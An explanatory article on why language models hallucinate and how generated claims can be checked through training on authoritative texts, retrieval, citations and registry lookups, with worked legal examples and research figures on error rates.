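# Checking the facts in language model answers: authoritative training, retrieval, citations and registry lookups

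## Four questions to ask of a generated claim

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that write text in answer to a request. Lawyers, doctors and researchers use them to draft documents that rely on court decisions, treatment guidelines, published studies and other outside authorities. A model can state something false, misreport a real document, or cite a document that doesn't exist, and the draft will read just as well as one with sound sources. Researchers call such output hallucination, which in the broad sense means a statement that a model presents as fact without support.

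### Why language models state falsehoods

A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the program computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers shape those probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. In post-training, they adjust it further so that it answers questions, follows instructions and makes fewer errors. The same calculation produces both true dates and plausible false ones, and the program looks nothing up unless a developer attaches a search tool or a database.

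In May 2025 Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave three different dates, all of them wrong. The paper explains such errors by comparing writing with a simpler task, sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors of the same form, and separate the two. Any language model can serve as the sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a cutoff (one divided by the number of possible errors), and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which sorts badly must also write badly:

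error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The two subtracted terms are usually small. A birthday has 364 wrong answers for each right one, so the ratio is tiny. The term δ is the difference between the share of the model's output above the cutoff and the share of real text above it, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero. The sorting error is therefore usually the main term. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so it easily sorts good spelling from bad. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the training text never mentioned a person's birthday, the model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

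If the training text mentions many facts only once, it has probably missed many others altogether. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" derives from this a rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

Invented references fit this account less well. Researchers list their publications on web pages and CVs, and other papers cite them, so few publications should be mentioned only once. Yet made-up references remain a prominent kind of hallucination, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) concede in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument that *Nature* published in April 2026. They suggest that a neural network is a poor store for exact titles and less reliable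 than a database, which is the main reason to look references up.

The theorem covers only models fresh from pretraining, and it does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that had a fixed list of questions and answers and returned "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. In the framework that Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, on which the later papers build, a fact is whatever the distribution of documents contains, whether or not it is true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates exactly when it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia.

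Post-training could teach a model to abstain (decline to answer) instead of guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers compete on reward guessing. Most of them give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* shows the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of them, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini two points ahead, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

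Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses *k* points, an answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average. This is better than the zero for abstaining only when *p* exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). With no penalty, any guess that might be right scores better on average than abstaining. A penalty of 3 sets the threshold at 75%. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores commercial question-answering products with a penalty of 4, which sets the threshold at 80%.

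Kalai and colleagues tested how well Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 follow such a rule. All four abstained more as the stated stakes rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below a program that never answers. Small open models did worse. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) added a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", and average abstention rose from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Those models were reacting to the wording of the instruction and hardly at all to the required confidence, so a high abstention rate is weak evidence that the remaining answers are reliable.

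### Claims, sources and registries

The first step in checking an answer is to split it into claims. A claim is the smallest statement that a reader can check separately. "The drug, approved in 2019, halves the risk of stroke" contains two claims, and one may be right while the other is wrong. A source is the document or record that an answer cites to support a claim. A registry is a maintained list of the valid members of a class, such as reported court cases, diagnosis codes, software packages, or DOIs (the permanent identifiers of scholarly papers).

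A source supports a claim if a careful reader, given only that source, would accept the claim. A claim that fails this test may be unsupported (the source does not contain it) or contradicted (the source conflicts with it). In an example of contradiction from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025), an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the model's summary states that the regulator rejected it.

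The word "hallucination" blurs these distinctions. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) lists ten kinds, including an invented industry report, a theory credited to the wrong scientist, a false count of Einstein's Nobel Prizes and a president long out of office. *PhantomBench* (2026) uses a much narrower definition. Its questions are about things that do not exist, and it counts every reply other than an abstention as a hallucination. The "hallucination rates" reported by two studies can therefore measure quite different failures.

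It is more useful to ask four separate questions about a claim and its source:

- Existence: does the cited thing exist?
- Support: does it support the claim?
- Truth: is the claim true?
- Currency: is the source still valid, or has someone since overruled, repealed, superseded or retracted it?

### One invented sentence, checked four ways

Suppose a model drafts this sentence for a lawyer. The case, the rule and all the facts that follow are invented.

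> A landlord must return a tenant's deposit within 30 days of the end of the lease. *Marlow v. Tennick Properties* (2011).

If a search of the reported cases finds no *Marlow*, the case does not exist. The claim about deposits may still be true, because the state's housing statute may well set a 30-day deadline. A tenant who relied on the sentence would then have the right deadline, but a lawyer who filed it would have cited a nonexistent case to a judge.

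*Marlow* may be a real case about who pays for a leaking roof. A search for it would then succeed, and a reader who stopped there would be worse off than before, because the claim would look checked. The claim is unsupported if the opinion never mentions deposits, and contradicted if the opinion gives a deadline of 60 days. A person or program has to read the opinion to find out.

The opinion may instead contain the words "30 days" and be wrong. Suppose the judge mentioned the figure in passing, misremembering a statute that gives 21 days, and nobody appealed because the outcome depended on the roof. If the model copies that sentence, the case exists, it supports the claim, and no later court has overruled it, but the claim is false. Comparing the answer with the opinion can't reveal the error, because the two agree, so a checker has to consult the statute.

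The judge may also have stated the law correctly in 2011, before the legislature cut the deadline to 14 days in 2019. The opinion still fully supports the claim, and the change appears only in later records. In this case the claim and its source are both out of date, but a source can lose its authority while the claim stays true. If a higher court had overruled *Marlow* on a point of procedure and the statute still gave 30 days, the claim would be true, but the lawyer would need a different authority for it.

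The four questions also differ in the work needed to answer them. Checking existence takes a lookup in a list, if a complete list exists. Checking support means reading one document carefully. Checking currency requires a record of what happened to that document afterwards, which some professions keep well and others hardly keep at all. There is no fixed procedure for checking truth, and in practice a checker settles for agreement with a source it has reason to trust more.

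### Counting errors

Every method of checking makes mistakes, and describing them takes three numbers. If 50 of 1,000 citations are fake, the base rate, which is the share of checked items that are wrong, is 5%. A checker that flags 45 of the 50 fakes has a detection rate of 90%. If it also flags 19 of the 950 genuine citations, its false positive rate is 2%. How far to trust a flag depends on all three numbers, and this matters a great deal for scholarly references.

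The base rate depends on how the items were chosen, not on the checker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports on hallucination in cases that users had flagged. Such a sample is useful for finding faults, but its error rate doesn't show how often the model errs in ordinary use.

It matters as much whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. If an answer contains 20 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. About 18% of such answers therefore contain at least one error. A vendor who advertises a 1% error rate and a critic who complains of 18% may be describing the same product. At a 5% error rate per claim, 64% of answers contain at least one error.

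Errors tend to cluster in the same answers, because a model that has misunderstood the question often gets several claims wrong at once. Published figures also mix definitions of an error. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers models since replaced, but it gives error rates both per claim and per response, measured on ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on. For gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI found that 4.5% of claims were incorrect and 4.8% of responses had at least one major incorrect claim. For the older o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. The average gpt-5-thinking response contained 7.2 correct claims, or roughly 7.5 claims in all, so if errors were independent, about 29% of responses would have contained at least one. Much of the gap between 29% and 4.8% is presumably because the rate per response counts only major errors.

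According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.2 reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of claims wrong and that 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error, about the rate expected if each response made seven independent claims. The same report gives an error rate of 1.1% of claims for GPT-5 Thinking, a quarter of the August 2025 figure for what appears to be the same model. The most likely reason is that the test changed. Readers can't compare an error rate with any other without knowing its date, model version, unit and definition of an error.

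### Which method addresses which question

Developers and professions have tried five main methods: training models further on authoritative texts (fine-tuning), fetching relevant documents for the model before it answers (retrieval), having the model attach citations, passing each claim to an automatic checker (often a second language model, called a judge model), and looking up names and numbers in a registry. The table shows what each can do when it works as intended.

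| Method | Existence | Support | Truth | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on authoritative texts | No check | No check | Can make true claims likelier; verifies none | Nothing after the training date |
| Answering from retrieved documents | Yes, for the documents fetched | Makes support likelier | Only as far as the documents are right | Only if the collection is up to date |
| Attaching citations | Gives a reader something to look up | Gives a reader something to compare | No check | No check |
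| Automatic claim checker | No check | Yes, with errors | Only against the evidence it receives | Only if that evidence is current |
| Registry lookup | Yes, if the registry is complete | No check | Only for facts the registry itself records | Only if the registry marks withdrawn entries |

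## Training a model on authoritative texts

A publisher of case law or medical guidelines might hope to make checking unnecessary by training a model on its own reliable texts. The proposal rests on an argument:

1. The texts are correct.
2. Training stores their facts in the model.
3. The model states those facts when a user asks about them.
4. So users can trust its answers.

The first three steps must all succeed for the model to answer correctly. If each succeeded for 90% of the facts, independently of the others, the model would answer about 73% of questions correctly.

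### How developers add texts to a model

Even a large law library holds far less text than a model needs to learn to write, so developers usually train an existing model further. They do this in two main ways.

Continued pretraining applies the original next-token training to the new documents, unchanged. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Developers usually make these adjustments smaller than in the original pretraining to limit the damage to what the model learned before.

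In supervised fine-tuning, a person or another model writes questions about a document along with the correct answers, and the training program adjusts the parameters until the model gives those answers a high probability. Each pass through the whole set of examples is called an epoch.

Both methods store facts only as the combined effect of many small adjustments to parameters that also hold everything else the model learned, so neither gives the model a document it can open later.

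### Whether the texts are correct

An authoritative collection contains many false statements. Law reports include dissents, overruled decisions and summaries of losing arguments, and medical journals include findings that later trials overturned. A lawyer knows that a dissent is not the law, but next-token training keeps no separate record of which statements are still valid. If a hundred opinions quote a 30-day deadline and one later statute cuts it to 14 days, mentions of the old deadline outnumber mentions of the new one in the training text by a hundred to one.

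If the publisher deleted everything out of date, it would lose the legal history that lawyers also ask about, and the model would probably still have learned the old rule from the web pages its original developer trained it on.

### Whether training stores new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test of the second premise in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked Google's PaLM 2-S model each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 17 answers per set. A fact counted as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with varying shares of unknown facts.

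The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate test questions peaked, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they had done almost no harm. With longer training it learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions fell. A simple equation fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of training set that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

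Learning a new fact therefore lowered accuracy about as much as practicing a known one raised it. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on the facts the model had known best was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% at the end of training. Gekhman and colleagues suggest stopping early or removing the unknown examples. Both remedies work by keeping the model from learning most of the new facts, which are the reason a publisher would train it.

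Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked small models from the start of training on biographies of invented people. The models first learned general patterns, such as which birthplaces were common. Their progress then stalled for a time almost proportional to the number of people. During the stall, they developed the internal connections that link a name to the details stored under it. They learned facts about individuals only after that.

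As soon as the models could recall details about people in their training data, they began to give confident wrong details about other people. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the models on new people, recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new training set helped the models recover but did not prevent the initial collapse.

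### Learning new facts without losing old ones

In 2026 Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the 2024 experiment on open models and looked for a fix. They kept only known facts, which the model got right under every set of examples, and unknown facts, which it never got right. They trained on 8,000 of each and held back a separate group of known facts for testing. The facts were largely unrelated, so a fall in accuracy on the held-back group meant that the model was losing facts it had known.

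The main figures are for Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small model, but larger models showed the same pattern. Within two epochs the model had learned the question format, and accuracy on the held-back facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. A model trained only on known facts stayed at 96%, so the loss came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

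The cure that preserved both old and new facts is called self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts and saved a frozen copy, the teacher. They then trained the working model, the student, on the full set while penalizing it for drifting from the teacher:

L = L_task + λ · L_distill

L_distill = average over tokens of τ² · KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities)

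L_task is the ordinary training penalty, which is high when the student gives the correct next token a low probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match. The temperature τ, set at 0.5, rescales both sets before the comparison, and λ, set at 1, weights the KL penalty. The student has to change its answer to a question about a new fact, but the KL term penalizes every other shift in its predictions.

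With this penalty, accuracy on the held-back facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the student learned the new facts almost as well as before (within 1.5 points). Methods that penalize changes in the parameters worked much less well, leaving accuracy on the held-back facts between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried updating only part of the model. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, while feed-forward layers process each position separately and appear to store many of the model's facts.

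| Layers updated | New facts learned | Held-back facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All, with no new facts in the training set | – | 95.8% |

Updating only the attention layers works well for teaching a model a task or a format, but is useless for teaching it the contents of a statute. Self-distillation and attention-only training also limited the loss of factual accuracy in training on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, where facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation, and 0.9 with attention-only training.

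To find out why new facts displace old ones, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million name-like places lowered its score on real places by as much as 39 points, while learning a million random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. If the model had run out of capacity or learned to guess, the identifiers should have done as much harm as the names. With 10,000 places of each type, forgetting rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names more closely resembled those of real cities.

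Their explanation treats the model as a memory in which each subject has an internal representation, or key. To a first approximation, learning one new fact shifts the score of any candidate answer to an old question by

learning rate × (effect on that answer) × (overlap between the new key and the old key)

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece shifts the model's answer for Milan towards Greece because the two keys overlap. The random identifier produces an equally large update, but it affects Milan much less because its key overlaps very little with Milan's. If the explanation carries over to professional texts, similar names could cause the same problem there. The names of drugs in one class often share an ending, and case names reuse surnames and government agencies.

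Another way to limit the damage is to give the model extra memory layers and update only selected parts of them. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) reports that models trained this way learned more and forgot less than models trained with the alternatives. A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), found that the method caused minimal forgetting, while updating the whole model taught it little and made it much worse at mathematics problems. Engineers increasingly seem able to control forgetting.

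Getting a model to learn a whole collection of documents is harder. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), Lin, Berges and colleagues had models generate their own study strategies for a set of documents, then trained them on the results. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 66% on short factual questions drawn from documents it had studied, compared with about 16% after plain fine-tuning. On FinanceBench, a test of financial questions, it scored 26%, compared with about 10%. These are large gains, but the model still missed about a third of the questions on the first test and three quarters on the second.

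### Whether the model states what it has stored

A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguished stored facts from known ones, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model usually supplied it when given the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered each of four questions about it correctly, two in each direction, such as "Where did Oasis play its first concert?" and, in reverse, "Which band first played at the Boardwalk club?"

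GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since replaced, had stored 95–98% of the facts. When they had to answer immediately, they could not reliably recall between a quarter and a third of the facts. When they could write out intermediate reasoning first, that share fell to 11–12%.

The failures were most common on rarely read facts, the kind a specialist collection contains. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-visited. GPT-5 also recalled fewer stored facts when the question reversed the order of the original text (74.0%) than when it followed that order (82.9%). A lawyer looking for authority asks in reverse order, starting from the holding to find the case name, which a law report gives first.

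### Rewarding accurate answers

Some developers try to make a model report more accurately what it has already stored. In 2023 Katherine Tian and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, scored them automatically for accuracy, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. FLAME, which Sheng-Chieh Lin and colleagues published in 2024, also replaced human-written training answers to factual questions with the model's own, because the human answers often contained facts new to the model.

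A model rewarded only for accuracy can avoid errors by saying very little. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports unintended outcomes when training used only a factuality reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore aims to increase both the share of an answer's claims that are true and the share of relevant facts that the answer covers. Its practical reward counts only facts that the base model could already state correctly, so the method doesn't push the model to guess at new ones. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) cites earlier findings that reinforcement learning can itself increase hallucination, an effect called the "hallucination tax".

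*Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (Hu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of training applied to Chinese law. The researchers first fine-tuned GLM4 Chat 9B on about 16,000 questions whose answers cited real statutes. In three further rounds, they had the model answer the training questions and dropped those it answered well. On the rest, they trained it to make the reference answer more probable and its own faulty answer less probable.

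The share of cited statutes with the right name, number and content rose from 6.5% to 26.9% after fine-tuning and to 38.4% after the third round. The figure for GPT-4o, a much larger general model of the time, was 16.0%. Specialist training clearly helped, but more than six in ten of the statutes the model cited still had the wrong name, number or content. Although its citations were more accurate than GPT-4o's, its legal claims scored slightly lower for truth (9.08 out of 10, against 9.30).

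### Training a model to name its source

If a model could name the document it learned a fact from, a reader could at least look that document up. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) proposed a method in which developers attach an identifier to every training document, then fine-tune the model to give the identifier along with its answer.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried the idea on realistic collections, with document titles as the identifiers. Adding the title to each document barely worked on its own. On questions about scientific papers, only 2.4% of the citations from Qwen-2.5-7B named the right paper. Huang and colleagues then added generated exercises, some of which named a document and asked for its facts, while others combined facts from several documents and cited each one. The figure for scientific papers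 rose to 32.6%, and the figure for newly written fictional documents rose from 2.4% to 24.4%.

The software let the model write only titles from the collection, so every cited document existed. More than two thirds of the citations on these two tests still named the wrong document, although the tests accept only one document per question and may miss others that support the answer. In a separate trial on the fictional documents, the model named the right title 95.2% of the time when given the full text, but only 54.2% when given a question and its own answer. Retrieval gave better citations than memory when the search worked well, but worse ones when the search was poor.

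### Training compared with retrieval

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared continued pretraining with retrieval on 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended. Some models were trained further on the relevant Wikipedia articles, with or without ten paraphrases of each passage. Others received passages from the articles along with the question.

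| Model | Unchanged | Trained on articles | Trained with paraphrases | Retrieval | Trained with paraphrases, plus retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% | 82.6% |

Retrieval worked much better than training on the articles, and models trained on them used retrieved passages less well than unchanged models did. The test favored retrieval somewhat, because the questions came from passages the search could return. Retrieval's advantage was usually smaller on established subjects such as anatomy and astronomy, which were already covered in the models' pretraining data.

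These are small models from 2023, and training methods have since improved, as the results for Active Reading show. Combining fine-tuning with retrieval doesn't always hurt either. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) describes earlier work in which the two together did better than either alone. Gains from fine-tuning on questions and answers are harder to interpret because the model may have learned the form of the expected answers without learning the facts, as *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) warns.

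### What perfect storage would leave undone

Even if a future method stored every fact in a correct collection and the model always recalled them, a reader would still have no source to inspect. The model would answer "14 days" without the statute, and the answer would look the same as one from a model that had stored the wrong number. If the model supplied a title from memory, that would also be a prediction that someone had to check.

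The facts would also go out of date. When a legislature changes a deadline, a publisher can correct one database record the same afternoon. A trained model keeps giving the old deadline until its owner trains it again, tests whether the change introduced errors in related facts, and replaces every copy in use.

The owner also could not easily tell which facts the model had stored. The sorting method of Gekhman and colleagues needs 170 answers per question, and Calderon and colleagues put the cost of testing one leading model on their 2,150 facts at about $500. Both methods also need the correct answer in advance, and anyone who has a reliable record of that answer can consult the record instead of the model.

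### What training on a field does improve

Supporters of specialist models can reply that training on legal or medical material may teach a model the field's vocabulary, its usual forms of reasoning, and how to read its documents, and that storing facts was never the main purpose. Gekhman and colleagues similarly argue that models acquire most of their facts in pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches them to use those facts better.

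Results from recent medical models support this reply. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 models on a suite of medical tests, using a weighted average win rate. On the tests with definite answers, MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.502, compared with 0.461 for the general version. The 4-billion-parameter medical version scored 0.378, compared with 0.321 for its general counterpart. The best general models still led, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 0.663, so a hospital that chose a small medical model over a large general one would have lost accuracy on these tests.

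Earlier evidence, by contrast, suggested that medical training usually did not help. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong (2024) compared ten medical language models with the general models they were built from. On questions about clinical notes, the medical versions did better in 26.7% of comparisons, tied in 16.7% and did worse in 56.7%. Warner and colleagues left out most older medical models as outdated, so the difference between the two studies' results may reflect better training methods as well as different tests.

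A model that has learned a field's vocabulary can also mislead readers by sounding more expert than it is. In a small experiment reported in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the old Llama 2 7B model on software documentation. Its answers were almost twice as long as the reference answers and used about 50% more specialist terms, but 18% of the answers were wrong, even though the test questions closely resembled the training set.

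The case for specialist training is stronger when the model will be given documents to answer from. Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, fine-tuned both the model that searches for documents and the model that writes the answer. Every strategy they tried improved the answers by about the same amount. They trained their models to find the right documents and answer from them, whereas Ovadia and colleagues trained theirs on the documents themselves and found that the models then used retrieved passages less well.

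## Answering from retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies a model with relevant text along with each question, without changing the model's parameters. The reader gets a source to inspect, but the method works only if the collection contains the right passage, the search finds it, and the model uses it correctly.

### From document to answer

A retrieval system first splits each document into passages, often of a few hundred words, because search works better on short texts about one subject than on whole books. But if a statute's heading reads "Repealed" and its text falls into the next passage, that passage will look like current law. Many systems therefore let neighboring passages overlap, or attach the document's title and page number to each one.

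When a question arrives, the system scores the passages against it. The standard formula for matching keywords is BM25, which dates from the 1990s:

score = sum over the question's words of IDF × *f*(*k* + 1) ÷ (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *b* × passage length ÷ average length))

Here *f* is the number of times the word appears in the passage, and *k* and *b* are constants, typically about 1.2 and 0.75. IDF (inverse document frequency) is large for words that few passages contain, so "escrow" counts for more than "the". Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. In a passage of average length, a word that appears once contributes 1 × IDF, one that appears twice contributes about 1.4 × IDF, and no word can contribute more than 2.2 × IDF, however often it appears. The length term keeps long passages from ranking higher just because they contain more words.

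BM25 is good at finding case names, drug names and section numbers, but it misses synonyms. If a tenant asks "When do I get my deposit back?", it may miss a statute providing that a lessor shall refund the security within 14 days, because the two share no important words.

Embeddings address this problem. A neural network converts each passage into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and developers train the network so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system converts the question in the same way and compares the lists, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

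similarity = (*q* · *p*) ÷ (|*q*| × |*p*|)

The cosine similarity is 1 when the question's list of numbers *q* and the passage's list *p* point in the same direction, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Embedding search finds the lessor's duty to refund, but it can confuse section 12 with section 13, or the 2018 edition of a guideline with the 2019 edition, because the texts are so similar. Many systems therefore run a keyword search as well and merge the results.

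The system computes the passage embeddings before it has a question to compare them with. A reranker is a slower model that processes the question and one passage together and scores how well they match. Running it on a million passages would take too long, so the system applies it only to the best 50 or 100 from the first search.

The top few passages then go into the prompt with the question and an instruction, typically to answer only from these passages and to say so if they don't contain the answer. The passages and the instruction change the probability of each token in the reply, but nothing forces each sentence to come from a passage.

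*Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (Martinon, Lorenzo de Brionne and colleagues, 2025) describes Alban, a system of this type that an international investment fund uses for due diligence. Due diligence is the examination of a company's papers before a purchase, and can involve more than 100,000 documents in a few weeks. Alban rewords the user's question, fetches the 15 passages with the closest embeddings, and gives them to GPT-4, which writes an answer with a source identifier after each statement.

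### From one search to many

Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system searched 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each and passed the best few to a small language model. In one version, it calculated the probability of an answer by averaging over those passages:

p(answer | question) = Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

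The first factor came from the similarity of the embeddings, so a passage that closely matched the question had more influence on the answer. Training on questions and answers, without labels for the right passage, could improve the search and the writing together, because any change that gave the right passage more weight also made the right answer more probable. Most later systems drop the averaging, place all the passages in one prompt, and use separately trained search and writing models.

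A single search often fails on a question that takes several steps. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, gives this example: in which month of 2017 did the European Medicines Agency grant orphan status to the drug with DrugBank ID DB11978? The agency's announcement may well give the drug's name but not its DrugBank number, so a researcher would look up the number to find the name, then search again using the name.

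In agentic search, the model writes a query, receives the results, and then searches again, opens a page or answers. On the FACTS search questions, where every model used the same search engine, the models averaged between three and five searches per question. Models that searched more were not always more accurate. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.4 searches and got 83.8% right, while Grok 4 Fast averaged 4.7 and got 67.3%.

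### Where the process breaks

Suppose the legislature has cut the deadline for returning a deposit to 14 days, and a tenant asks a retrieval system what the deadline is. The system can give a wrong answer in several ways.

**The answer is not in the collection.** If the publisher never loaded the housing statute, the right reply is that the documents don't contain the answer, but the model may instead supply "30 days" from memory. Martinon and colleagues included 22 unsuitable questions in their test of Alban to see whether it would abstain, and it answered some of them.

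Web search also has gaps, some of them legal. The BBC, for example, restricts automated copying of its site. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a test built entirely from BBC articles, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. The paper suggests that this difference may reflect which companies respect the restrictions as much as the quality of the search.

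**The documents contain the answer, but the search misses it.** The search may return the section on commercial leases, which gives 60 days. A model that answers "60 days" has reported that passage faithfully. In the news study, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but models found English pages that gave 10–12% and answered from those.

**The model ignores or misreads the passage.** The statute may say 14 days after the tenant supplies a new address, but the answer may leave out the condition. Alban had a passage giving a company's average staff utilization for 2017 as 66.5%, but reported that figure for 2019. A model can also answer from its training instead of the passage. This is most likely when the law has recently changed.

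**The collection is wrong or out of date.** If it holds the 2011 court opinion but not the later amendment, the system will answer "30 days" even with a perfect search and a careful reading. Lewis and colleagues showed this by swapping a 2016 copy of Wikipedia for a 2018 copy and asking about 82 world leadership posts whose holders had changed between the two dates. Accuracy was about 70% when the copy matched the year in the question. It fell to 12% when the system used the 2018 copy for questions about 2016, and to 4% when it used the 2016 copy for questions about 2018. The experiment also showed a strength of the method, because replacing the copy updated the answers without any retraining.

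Adding the amendment doesn't remove the old opinion. BM25 and embeddings measure how well a passage matches the question, not whether it is still law, so an opinion that discusses deposits for three pages may outrank a one-line amendment. The publisher has to remove superseded texts or mark them so that the system can filter them out.

The question can also contain a false assumption. If a tenant asks when "the 30-day deadline" begins, and the deadline is not 30 days, the search includes that error. Suzgun and colleagues altered small details in questions about real news events, and models that had scored 88–96% on accurate questions scored 19–70% on the altered ones. The most vulnerable model accepted the invented detail 64% of the time.

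### Finding the source and using it

The news study gives the most direct count of how often each failure occurs. On each of 14 days in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues generated multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reporting in six languages and put them to six chatbots with web search, collecting 12,600 answers. Overall accuracy was 88.1%, ranging from 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 69.0% for the older GPT-4o mini, with GPT-5 at 85.0%. Three language models then sorted the 1,497 errors by cause, and a majority vote decided most cases.

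| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Search found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% |
| Search found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| Right information, but in a form the scoring program couldn't process | 9.2% |
| Model overrode the evidence it had found | 8.2% |
| Model attached a fact to the wrong person, organization or place | 4.5% |
| Model misread the right source | 3.3% |
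| Model confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
| Model dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

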